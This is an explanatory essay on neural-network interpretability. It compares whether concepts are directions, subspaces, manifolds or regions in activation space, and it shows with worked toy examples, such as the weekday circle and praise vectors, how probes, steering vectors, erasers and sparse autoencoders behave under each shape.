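# What shape a concept has inside a neural network, and why the methods that use concepts disagree

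## What is a concept inside a network, and what shapes could it have?

Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside trained neural networks. Much of it studies concepts, which are properties such as sentiment, honesty or the day of the week. Researchers try to read concepts from a network's internal numbers, or to change them by altering those numbers. Both tasks require an assumption about the mathematical form a concept takes. The most common assumption is that each concept is a straight line through a space of many dimensions. Other researchers argue for flat planes, curves or bounded regions, and methods built on different assumptions sometimes give conflicting answers about the same model.

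### Activations and activation space

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to the list it received, so an activation is a running total of the earlier layers' outputs (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The list usually has thousands of entries. If each entry is treated as a coordinate, the activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, called activation space.

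A layer with only two numbers per input is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it produces these activations:

| Input | Activation |
|---|---|
| "film" | (2, 0) |
| "meal" | (0, 2) |
| "wonderful film" | (5, 4) |
| "wonderful meal" | (3, 6) |

The word "wonderful" shifts the activations of both nouns by the same amount, (3, 4), so that shift is an obvious candidate for the concept of praise. These numbers are invented and tidier than real activations ever are, but they are enough to show what each method computes.

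Researchers don't fully agree on what counts as a concept. Barez and colleagues define it as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that someone can identify across contexts, even if no human language has a word for it. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) define it more narrowly as a set of possible outcomes, such as gender with two labels or profession with 28. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the common alternative term "feature". They tried three definitions and tentatively settled on properties that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, meaning a single entry in the list, though they admit this is slightly circular. The definition matters because a shape that suits a yes-or-no property like praise may not suit one with 28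 values.

### Four candidate shapes

A **direction** is a line through activation space, and a concept has this shape if its strength is the distance moved along the line. Height above sea level works this way, since one number describes it fully and a larger number always means higher up. If *v* is an arrow of length one along the line and *h* is the activation, the strength is *v*·*h*, the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the toy layer, the arrow (3, 4) has length 5, so *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The two plain nouns then score 1.2 and 1.6 for praise, and the two praised ones score 6.2 and 6.6.

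Some concepts seem to need several numbers, as a position in a city needs a distance east and a distance north. The natural shape for these is a **subspace**, a flat set such as a plane. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for concepts with many values, writes it as all points *Lq* + *b*. The columns of *L* are the directions that span the plane, *q* sets how far to go along each of them, and *b* is an offset, so the plane need not pass through the origin.

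A **manifold** is a smooth set of low dimension that may bend. The tip of a clock's hour hand traces one. The time alone fixes where the tip is, but because the path is a circle, eleven o'clock is close to one o'clock. In symbols, a circular concept is the set of points *b* + *r*(*u*₁ cos *s* + *u*₂ sin *s*), where *b* is the center, *r* is the radius, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are perpendicular arrows of length one, and *s* runs once around the circle. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A manifold need not form a closed loop. In *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire trained a small model to predict frames of a video game in which a car drives up and down a valley, and found that the activations representing the car's position lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car moved smoothly, but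 moving it in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images and sometimes made the car jump to a different place.

A **region** is one cell of a partition of the space. A concept has this shape if it matters only whether an activation is inside the cell, not where in the cell it is. Countries on a map are regions, and a village ten metres inside the French border is as much in France as Paris is. A simple way to draw the cells is to pick a set of centres and assign every activation to the nearest, so that the cell of centre *μ* is the set of all *h* with ‖*h* − *μ*‖ ≤ ‖*h* − *μ*ⱼ‖ for every other centre *μ*ⱼ. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran et al., 2026) uses a softer version, fitting a mixture of Gaussian clouds to the activations. Each cloud has a centre and a few directions of its own along which its points vary.

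These shapes overlap. A direction is a one-dimensional subspace, and a subspace is a flat manifold. A threshold on a direction, *v*·*h* > *t*, divides the space into two regions with a flat boundary.

The reverse inference is less safe. Suppose "wonderful" had moved "film" by (3, 4) but "meal" by (1, 6). The praised inputs would sit at (5, 4) and (1, 8), whose entries add up to 9 in both cases, while the entries of each plain noun add up to 2. Any threshold between 2 and 9 would still separate them perfectly, yet no single shift would turn both nouns into their praised versions. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the general point that good separation by a linear classifier does not guarantee a consistent direction for manipulating the concept. Similarly, a circle always fits inside a plane, so a method that looks for planes can find the one containing the days of the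 week, but that plane also contains the centre of the circle, which does not represent any day. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) stresses that distance on a manifold is informative too, which an account based only on directions leaves out.

### What goes into each method and what comes out

**Probing** trains a simple classifier on activations with labels, such as "praise" and "no praise". The classifier is usually linear, which means it consists of a list of weights and a threshold. In the toy layer, the weights (0.6, 0.8) with a threshold of 4 classify all four inputs correctly.

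**Steering** uses a vector to change a model's behaviour while it runs. The standard method replaces the activation *h* with *h* + *λo*, where *o* is the steering vector and *λ* sets the strength. For *o*, researchers often use the mean difference, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In this example, the mean difference is (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4), and adding it to the activation for "film" gives exactly the activation for "wonderful film".

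**Representation engineering** combines reading and steering. Researchers use contrasting inputs, such as instructions to be honest and instructions to lie, to derive an object that represents the concept, which they can then use to monitor or control the model. That object is most often a vector. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers, also describes matrices and combinations of the two, and points out that each choice involves an assumption about geometry.

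**Concept erasure** uses labelled activations to find a transformation that removes the concept. The usual goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. The simplest transformation subtracts from each activation its component along *v*. In the toy layer, this sends "film" and "wonderful film" to the same point, (1.28, −0.96), and both versions of "meal" to (−0.96, 0.72), so it removes praise but keeps film and meal distinct.

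**Unlearning** changes a trained network's weights to try to remove specific knowledge, or at least stop the network from showing it. It uses examples of the knowledge to remove and, usually, examples of knowledge to keep.

**Sparse autoencoders**, the main form of dictionary learning, need no labels. From a very large collection of activations, they learn a long list of vectors, called atoms, and a way to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. For the toy layer, the atoms could be (2, 0) for film, (0, 2) for meal and (3, 4) for praise, and "wonderful film" is then film plus praise. Someone still has to work out what each atom stands for, typically by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. Wehner and colleagues note that a concept of interest is not guaranteed to be on the list.

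Methods with the same name can assume different shapes for a concept. Appapogu and colleagues use the mean difference in two ways. When examples either have a concept or lack it, the difference between the two group averages gives one direction. When there are many classes, such as different animals, they take the differences between every pair of class averages, and the main directions among those differences span a subspace.

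### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that concepts are directions became famous through word embeddings, lists of numbers that a network learns for individual words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the embedding of "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if gender were a fixed shift. The result did not generalize well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a popular set of embeddings, reached 75% accuracy on an early analogy test but fell below 30% on a larger one. Alain and Bengio trained linear probes on vision models and found that concepts such as cats and dogs became easier to extract in deeper layers, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026).

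Elhage and colleagues generalized these observations into the linear representation hypothesis, which is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. One of their arguments is that this encoding is efficient. A network's arithmetic is mostly multiplying by weights and adding, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept stored as a direction in one step, whereas a non-linear encoding would take several layers to decode.

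Many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is odd if each concept has its own direction and the network could line those directions up with its neurons. They explained this with superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. The toy layer, for example, stores three atoms in a space of two numbers. Only two directions can be perpendicular in a plane, so some must overlap, and reading one concept then picks up traces of another.

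Elhage and colleagues showed when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, even though the features then interfere with each other. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was absent. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates the interference in the pentagon, where neighbouring directions are 72° apart. When two neighbouring features are both active at full strength, reading either one gives 1.31 instead of 1. Spaces with more dimensions can hold many features with less interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially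 with the number of dimensions. Whether large language models store features this way remains open. Barez and colleagues class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, partly because neurons with mixed responses can arise without it.

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a Google DeepMind researcher, separated two versions of the linear hypothesis. In the weak version, some or many concepts are directions. In the strong version, all or the vast majority are, so every activation is roughly a weighted sum of concept directions: *h* ≈ *α*₁*v*₁ + *α*₂*v*₂ + … Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong version speculative, because even many successful examples are little evidence about the concepts nobody has examined. A plan to list every concept in a model and check each for danger depends on something like the strong version, but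 steering one behaviour along one direction does not.

Taken literally, the strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, has already failed. Besides the circle of weekdays, Lee and colleagues list numbers that lie on a spiral and a small recurrent network that stores token positions in concentric layers. But part of the dispute is over what "linear" means. Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original definition had combined two claims. The first is that concepts are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly, so that concepts combine by addition and a stronger instance is a scaled-up copy of a weaker one. Olah thinks the second claim is more fundamental, and a circle can satisfy it, so the weekday circle refutes the hypothesis only if concepts have to be one-dimensional.

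According to Lee and colleagues, the weak form has the opposite problem. Almost nothing could refute it, because any counterexample can be dismissed as not one of the "some". They propose testing a narrower statement that specifies the model, layer, concept and data, and separates two questions. The first is whether a linear function of the activation predicts the concept to within a stated error. The second is whether the model uses that information, so that changing it changes the output to match.

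A claim that a network represents a concept linearly needs to specify how the concept is labelled. Nanda and colleagues probed a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. The same type of probe on the same network reached 99% when the labels were changed to "my piece" and "your piece". Such a claim also needs to specify the layer, because the main theoretical results, including Park and colleagues' work on a "causal inner product", cover only the final layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network.

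Few papers examine the linear representation hypothesis itself. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They sorted 67 papers into eight overlapping types. Eleven papers report supporting examples, six report counterexamples, and two run formal statistical tests. The largest group by far, with 38 papers, assumes the hypothesis to justify using linear probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders. A few of those 38 also supply evidence for it, but most take it as given.

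So there are two kinds of explanation when methods disagree, for example when a probe detects a concept but steering along the same direction fails to change it. One method may have assumed a shape that the concept does not have. Or the assumed shape may be right, and the disagreement may come from the data, the labels, the layer or the strength of the intervention. In Othello, it came from the labels. The question is which explanation applies to each conflict, and what experiment could tell them apart.

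## What would each shape lead the methods to find?

Each method has a shape built into it, so if we know a concept's shape, we can predict most of what each method should find. Wehner and colleagues point out that the weights of a linear probe cannot capture the non-linear aspects of a concept, and that a steering function that only pushes along a straight line fails for a concept that doesn't lie along one. Given good labels, a suitable layer and a network that uses the concept, we can therefore predict where a probe, a steering vector, an eraser and a sparse autoencoder should agree and where they should conflict.

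### Directions and subspaces

Praise in the toy layer is a direction, since "wonderful" shifts every noun by (3, 4). A linear probe can read it, and a more flexible probe can't do better, because the distance along the line contains all the information about praise. Adding the steering vector shifts every input in the same way, and doubling the strength doubles the shift. Subtracting the component along the line prevents any classifier, linear or not, from detecting praise. A sparse autoencoder needs one atom for it, whose weight is the strength of the praise. A concept with two poles, such as hot and cold, takes two opposite atoms, because the weights in a standard sparse autoencoder can't be negative.

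Steering along a direction should also leave other concepts unchanged, but only if the space has enough dimensions to keep their directions perpendicular. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes an ideal case in which concepts that don't interfere logically have perpendicular directions, and steering is stable and lossless. It also gives a counterexample with three concepts in two dimensions, where pushing one concept moves the others. The toy layer has the same problem. Adding (3, 4) to "film" raises the second coordinate, which stands for "meal", from 0 to 4, while plain "meal" only reaches 2. Side effects from steering are therefore weak evidence against a direction.

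If a network represents position in a city as a two-dimensional subspace, a linear probe can read distance east, but it gives no information about distance north, so reading the full position takes one probe per dimension. Steering still works by addition, because "two kilometres east and one north" is the same vector wherever the trip starts. A point halfway along a straight line between two positions represents the real place halfway between them.

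Erasure is the first method to give sharply different results for a subspace and a single direction. After an eraser removes the east–west direction, a linear probe can still recover the north–south position. To hide the position completely, the eraser must remove the whole subspace. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) examines the hypothesis that all the information about a concept lies in one linear subspace. Linear erasure removed most of the information about verbal number (whether a verb is singular or plural) and about some sentiment concepts in restaurant reviews. That result fits a subspace, but it fits a single direction or a curve inside the subspace equally well.

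A sparse autoencoder should represent a subspace with a small, fixed group of atoms that are active together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls this "capture". Many different groups of atoms span the same subspace, so two training runs can produce different atoms that both represent it correctly. The paper suggests this is one reason the learned atoms vary so much between runs.

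### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week show what happens when a concept's shape is curved. In this idealised illustration, the seven days are equally common and sit exactly 360/7 ≈ 51.4° apart on a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the later layers pick whichever day is nearest in angle. The spacing is less even in real models. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found neighbouring days between 44° and 60° apart in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta.

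| Day | Position | Score on a Wednesday probe | Position left after erasing "Wednesday or not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | −0.78 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.90 | −0.43 |

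A linear probe can pick out any day here without error. With Wednesday's own position as the probe's weights, Wednesday scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Wednesday from the other days. By symmetry, the same approach works for every other day.

Steering goes less well. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, write the straight path between two activations as (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *th*₁, for *t* from 0 to 1. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, this path is at (0.05, 0.22), which is 0.22 from the centre of the circle and 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday. Those two days are only 0.87 apart. The angle also changes unevenly along the straight path, so Tuesday or Wednesday is the nearest day for 29% of it, compared with two thirds of the arc.

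Manifold steering moves along the curve instead of in a straight line. It interpolates the position on the curve, which here is the angle, then converts each intermediate position back into an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along the straight path made probability jump between non-adjacent days, while steering along the curve moved it through the days in order.

An open curve causes a similar problem. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), the concept is the mean of a bell-shaped distribution that a language model predicts. The researchers steered along the straight line between the average activations for means of 300 and 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the distribution was much too wide. Steering along the curve kept the width roughly constant.

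Now suppose we add a fixed Wednesday vector to Monday. The other six days average out to minus one sixth of Wednesday's position, so the mean difference between Wednesday and the rest points at Wednesday. Its length is 1.17, which we scale to 1 to simplify the arithmetic. Adding this vector once gives (0.78, 0.97), which is at the same angle as Tuesday, 51°. At strength 2 the angle is 74°, still nearer to Tuesday than to Wednesday at 103°. At strength 3 the angle is 84° and the nearest day is Wednesday, but the activation is 2.9 from the centre, almost three times as far out as any real day.

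Some methods rescale the activation to a normal length after the addition, according to Wehner and colleagues. Rescaling would bring the strength-3 result back onto the circle, but it would still be 19° short of Wednesday.

A different contrast, "Wednesday minus Monday", takes Monday exactly to Wednesday at strength 1. But the same vector doesn't mean "two days later" from every day, because it takes Friday to a point nearest Thursday, 2.2 from the centre, instead of to Sunday. A rotation by two steps would work from every day. An experiment that started only from Monday would not reveal this error, so the choice of test inputs can hide the fact that a method assumes the wrong shape.

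If an eraser removes the direction for "Wednesday or not", one axis remains, with Wednesday at 0 and the other six days spread symmetrically on both sides, so their average is also 0. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a widely used eraser, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same average activation. So after this erasure, no linear classifier can pick out Wednesday better than a constant guess. But every other day is at least 0.43 from Wednesday, so the rule "within 0.2 of zero" still finds Wednesday perfectly. *MANCE* (2026) makes the general point that after LEACE has matched the averages, a non-linear probe can still use differences in how widely the classes spread.

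In that theorem, to "beat" a constant guess means to have a lower average loss, for the convex losses commonly used to train linear probes. Other scores can behave differently. If a researcher labels everything above −0.2 as Wednesday, the rule labels Wednesday correctly but also includes three of the other six days. Its accuracy is 57%, worse than the 86% from always guessing "not Wednesday". But its balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two classes, is 75%, compared with 50% for a constant guess. Two teams could therefore erase the same direction from the same activations and disagree about whether it worked, only because they chose different scores.

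Removing the whole plane sends all seven days to the same point, so no classifier of any kind can tell them apart. LEACE would remove the plane by itself if it were given seven labels, one for each day, instead of "Wednesday or not". So an incomplete erasure could come from assuming one direction or from using a yes-or-no label.

A sparse autoencoder can rebuild the circle in at least two ways, if we ignore the constant offset that many autoencoders also learn. It can use three atoms placed 120° apart, with at most two active at a time. Three are needed because the weights are non-negative, so two atoms reach only the wedge between them. It can also use seven atoms, one for each day, with one active at a time. Either set of atoms can rebuild all seven days exactly.

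The sparsity penalty favours seven atoms over three. If one of the three atoms points at Monday, the weights add up to 1.64 for an average day, compared with 1 for the seven-atom list. Counting active atoms also favours the seven-atom list, with seven activations over the week compared with 13 for the three-atom solution. The three-atom solution is also harder to compute, because a standard encoder calculates each weight as a linear function cut off at zero, which can't produce exactly the weights needed.

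The same pressure leads autoencoders to tile a full circle. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on toy data from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as more atoms covered smaller arcs. They worry that an autoencoder might use its atoms on a common curve and miss rarer concepts. But the autoencoders stopped tiling when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, so a curved concept leads to many narrow atoms only under some conditions.

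### Regions

The circle becomes a set of regions if each day is the centre of a cell and an eighth cell, for "no day mentioned", is centred at the origin. Each activation belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. No single linear threshold can isolate "no day", because its centre is the average of the other seven, so any linear score that is positive at the origin is also positive for at least one day.

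The non-linear rule "less than 0.5 from the origin" classifies all eight centres correctly. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) reports experiments in which a non-linear classifier also stayed highly accurate in layers where linear separation often failed.

But a linear probe can succeed here if it compares several scores. The centre *μ* nearest to *h* is the one with the largest value of *μ*·*h* − ‖*μ*‖²/2, and for each cell this score is a linear function of *h*. A probe that computes all eight scores and picks the largest gets every cell right. So a linear probe could fail or succeed on this concept depending on whether it has one output or eight.

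With the extra cell, the straight steering path from Monday to Thursday is now in the "no day" cell for 47% of its length, and it never enters the cells for Tuesday or Wednesday. This resembles another observation by Wurgaft and colleagues, who found that near the middle of a straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

If a concept is a region, a small push should do very little, a push across the boundary should change the output suddenly, and pushing further into the new region should have no added effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports this pattern. When the researchers moved gradually from one activation to another after the first layer, the output hardly changed within a region but changed sharply at its edge. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) also describes activations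 as robust to small perturbations, a phenomenon known as activation plateaus.

If a concept's location is what matters, steering should move the activation toward that location. *From Directions to Regions* does this by replacing the activation *h* with (1 − *α*)*h* + *αμ*, which moves it part of the way to the centre *μ*. At *α* = 1 this reaches Wednesday from any day, without the overshoot from adding a vector. But setting *α* = 1 also overwrites everything else in the activation, so in practice *α* has to be smaller.

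Only the directions that join the centres affect which centre is nearest, so only those matter for an eraser. With n cells, there are at most n − 1 of them, and removing them all makes the centres coincide. A non-linear classifier might still succeed if activations spread more widely around some centres than around others.

The prediction for a sparse autoencoder depends on its encoder. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out where in activation space an atom can be active. In the ReLU and JumpReLU designs, it can be active anywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs assume that a linear threshold can separate each concept from the rest. The TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest weights, assumes that concepts differ in angle. The seven days satisfy both assumptions, but "no day" satisfies neither. A ReLU autoencoder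 could indicate "no day" only by having no active atoms.

### Comparing the predictions

| If the concept is a… | Linear probe | Adding a steering vector | Eraser | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Direction** | One score reads the full strength, and a non-linear probe does no better | Works from any starting point, and the shift grows with strength | Removing one direction defeats every classifier | One atom, or two opposite ones |
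| **Subspace** | Reading the value takes several scores | The same vector works from any starting point, and halfway points are meaningful | Removing one direction leaves the others linearly readable; removing all of them defeats every classifier | A small group of atoms active together |
| **Manifold** | Can pick out single values, but on a closed loop no single score gives the position | The right vector depends on the starting point, and straight paths leave the curve | After the removal of one direction, a non-linear classifier can still succeed; removing the surrounding subspace defeats it | Often many atoms, each active on a short stretch |
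| **Region** | Works by comparing scores between cells; a single threshold fails for an enclosed cell | Little effect, then a sudden switch; moving towards a centre works better | Removing all directions between centres works, unless the cells differ in spread | One atom per cell if the cell suits the encoder, otherwise a mixture |

The probe column is the least useful for telling the shapes apart, because some kind of linear probe can succeed in every row. Combinations of results are more informative. If a non-linear probe still finds the concept after an eraser has removed one direction, the concept was not confined to that direction. If the halfway point of a straight path produces the halfway value, that favours a flat shape over a curved one. Gradually increasing the strength of a push can reveal the plateaus we would expect if the concept is a region.

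*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) combines linear and non-linear readings. If even a non-linear reading fails, the concept isn't available at that layer, and no steering method can work. If a non-linear reading succeeds but a linear one fails, the paper predicts that mean-difference steering will fail too. It also predicts that steering works where the linear reading is good, but this prediction may not extend from yes-or-no concepts to concepts with many values. On the day circle, linear probes read every day perfectly, yet adding the Wednesday vector to Monday produces Tuesday.

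A method's success therefore doesn't show that the concept has the shape the method assumes. On the same seven points, probes would suggest seven directions and a seven-label eraser would suggest a plane. A sparse autoencoder could rebuild every day perfectly from seven atoms that look like unrelated concepts. Even successful steering along the circle doesn't show that the concept is a continuous ring, because the arithmetic doesn't require the points between days to mean anything. Gupta and colleagues argue that in real models they don't. Steering around the circle near the output changed the predictions smoothly, but steering at an early layer changed them in steps, which looks more like seven separate states.

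Agreement between two methods can also mislead. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) considers directions that both predict and control behaviours such as answering correctly or safely. It proposes that the model's own probability distribution over answers organizes these directions. On that view, a probe and a steering vector could both succeed using a direction that doesn't represent correctness or safety.

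## Are a probe's direction and a steering vector the same kind of object?

A linear probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists with one number for each coordinate of the activation, and researchers often treat them as interchangeable. They add a probe's weights to activations to steer, or measure the angle between a probe and a steering vector to check whether both methods found the same concept. The toy layer doesn't show the risk of doing this, because its steering vector for praise, (3, 4), points in the same direction as the probe's weights, (0.6, 0.8).

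But the two lists do different jobs. A steering vector is a displacement that takes one activation to another, while a probe is a measuring rule that turns an activation into a score. They differ in the same way as a shopping list and a price list. The shopping list might contain 2 kilograms of flour and 3 litres of milk, and the price list gives a price per kilogram and a price per litre. The bill is the sum of each quantity times its price. If the shop switches from kilograms to grams, the quantity of flour is multiplied by 1,000 and its price is divided by 1,000. The bill stays the same, but the angle between the two lists changes with the units, so the angle has no meaning.

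### Stretching one axis

If we double the first coordinate of every activation in the toy layer and halve the weights that the next layer applies to that coordinate, the network's outputs don't change.

| | Original layer | First coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|
| "film" | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| "wonderful film" | (5, 4) | (10, 4) |
| Steering vector for praise | (3, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Probe weights for praise | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.8) |
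| Probe score of "film" | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Probe score of "wonderful film" | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Cosine between steering vector and probe | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The steering vector still turns "film" into "wonderful film", and the probe still gives the same scores, but the cosine between them has changed. (The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.) If we multiply the first coordinate by ten instead of two, the cosine falls to 0.21, and both still work as before.

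If an invertible matrix *A* turns every activation *h* into *Ah*, a displacement *v* becomes *Av*. To keep every score the same, the probe's weights *w* must become *A*⁻ᵀ*w*, where *A*⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of *A*.

Using the probe's weights as a steering vector therefore has different effects in the two versions of the layer. In the original, adding five times the weights takes "film" exactly to "wonderful film". In the stretched version, it takes "film" to (5.5, 4), well short of (10, 4).

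This problem comes up in practice because researchers often rescale each coordinate before they train a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes from a model and its successor. On the raw activations, the cosines in one comparison ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the data split, because a few coordinates with very large values dominated the result. The paper therefore puts both models on the same scale before comparing directions, and does not interpret the raw cosines.

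Yao, Li and Liu (2026) prove in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning probes into displacements that stays consistent under every invertible linear transformation is the useless one that turns every probe into zero. For example, a probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the first coordinate. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate leaves this probe unchanged, so under a consistent rule it must also leave the matching displacement unchanged, which means the displacement has the form (*x*, 0). Adding the first coordinate to the second also leaves the probe unchanged, but it moves (*x*, 0) to (*x*, *x*), so *x* must be zero.

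Converting a probe's direction into a steering vector, or the reverse, requires choosing an inner product, which is a rule that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product is one choice, but the stretch shows that there is no reason to prefer it unless some property of the network provides one.

### An inner product for the last layer

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for an inner product that reflects meaning. They distinguish three versions of the linear representation hypothesis:

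- In the subspace version, differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" all lie along one line.
- In the measurement version, a linear probe can read the concept.
- In the intervention version, adding a suitable vector changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

Park and colleagues worked out how these are related at the last step of a language model. The model has one vector *λ* for the text so far and a fixed vector *γ* for each word in its vocabulary, and the probability of a word is proportional to exp(*λ*·*γ*). The constant of proportionality cancels in the ratio of two words' probabilities, so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are *λ*·(*γ*(queen) − *γ*(king)). If the subspace version holds for the word vectors, the direction shared by such differences can be used to measure the concept in *λ*. Park and colleagues see this direction as a kind of ideal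 probe, because a trained probe can also pick up correlations. If French text were mostly about men, for example, a probe trained to detect French could partly detect gender.

A steering vector is a displacement of *λ*. The steering vector for gender should correspond to the difference between contexts like "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". This difference changes the odds for gender but not for any concept that can vary independently of gender. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and English-to-French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian aren't. The steering vector for gender must therefore score above zero on the measuring rule for gender, and exactly zero on the rule for every concept separable from gender.

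In an invented two-dimensional example, the measuring rule for gender (male to female) is (1, 0) and the rule for language (English to French) is (1, 1). The steering vector for gender has to score zero on the language rule, so it is (1, −1). The steering vector for language has to score zero on the gender rule, so it is (0, 1). Steering with the gender rule itself would raise both the gender and language scores by 1, so "king" might turn into "reine" instead of "queen".

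A causal inner product is one that makes the measuring rules of separable concepts perpendicular. In the example, the matrix *M* with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) defines one. Multiplying by *M* also converts each rule into the right steering vector: (1, 0) becomes (1, −1), and (1, 1) becomes (0, 1). The probe and the steering vector are therefore a single direction under this inner product. Park and colleagues prove that this works in general, as long as there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

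Finding *M* from a list of concepts would require thousands of concepts, one for each dimension. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are independent. From this they derive *M* up to one free number per dimension. They set all of these numbers to 1, without claiming a principled reason, which makes *M* the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

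They tested the idea on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. For each word pair, they averaged the differences between the two words in each of the concept's other pairs, then checked whether the left-out pair's difference pointed the same way. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs matched the average direction much more closely than random word pairs did. The exception was thing-to-part, as in "bus" and "seats". They then converted the gender rule into a steering vector and added it to contexts such as "Long live the". The odds of "queen" over "king" rose, while the odds of "King" over "king" stayed the same. At higher strengths, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

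In LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular, which the researchers didn't expect. In Gemma-2B, a smaller Google model, only the causal inner product did. So the harm from confusing the two kinds of object may depend on the model.

The theory covers only the last layer because its proofs require a formula that goes directly from *λ* to word probabilities, but most steering happens in earlier layers. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), which also studies probing and steering at the output, leaves intermediate layers to future research. The theory also assumes that every pair for a concept differs in exactly the same direction. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) trained an image network on simple coloured shapes and compared the shift between two shapes in one colour with the same shift in another.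 The cosine between these shifts levelled off well below 1. The lower this cosine, the more errors their theory predicts when a shape probe trained on red objects is applied to blue ones.

### Perpendicular by default

The most serious challenge is to the evidence that separable concepts are perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that almost any set of concepts would have passed this test. They mostly reran experiments from Park, Choe and colleagues' (2025) follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "animal". The extended theory predicts, for example, that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal".

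Golechha and colleagues found the same pattern where it shouldn't appear. Joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, although we would expect them to point in opposite directions. The pattern also appeared for nonsense categories filled with random objects, and even for random word vectors with no training.

They give two reasons. First, the cosines between random directions in *n* dimensions average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, or about 0.02 for the Gemma model, which has 2,048 dimensions. Second, using the inverse covariance matrix is equivalent to "whitening" the word vectors, or rescaling them so that they spread equally in all directions. This brings them closer to perpendicular. In a model with at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular, and the predictions would then hold for any categories. For example, suppose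 the vectors for the letters a, b and c are perpendicular and have length 1, and the vector for an invented category, "blegg", is their average. The step from "blegg" to "a" is then perpendicular to "blegg", whatever "blegg" means.

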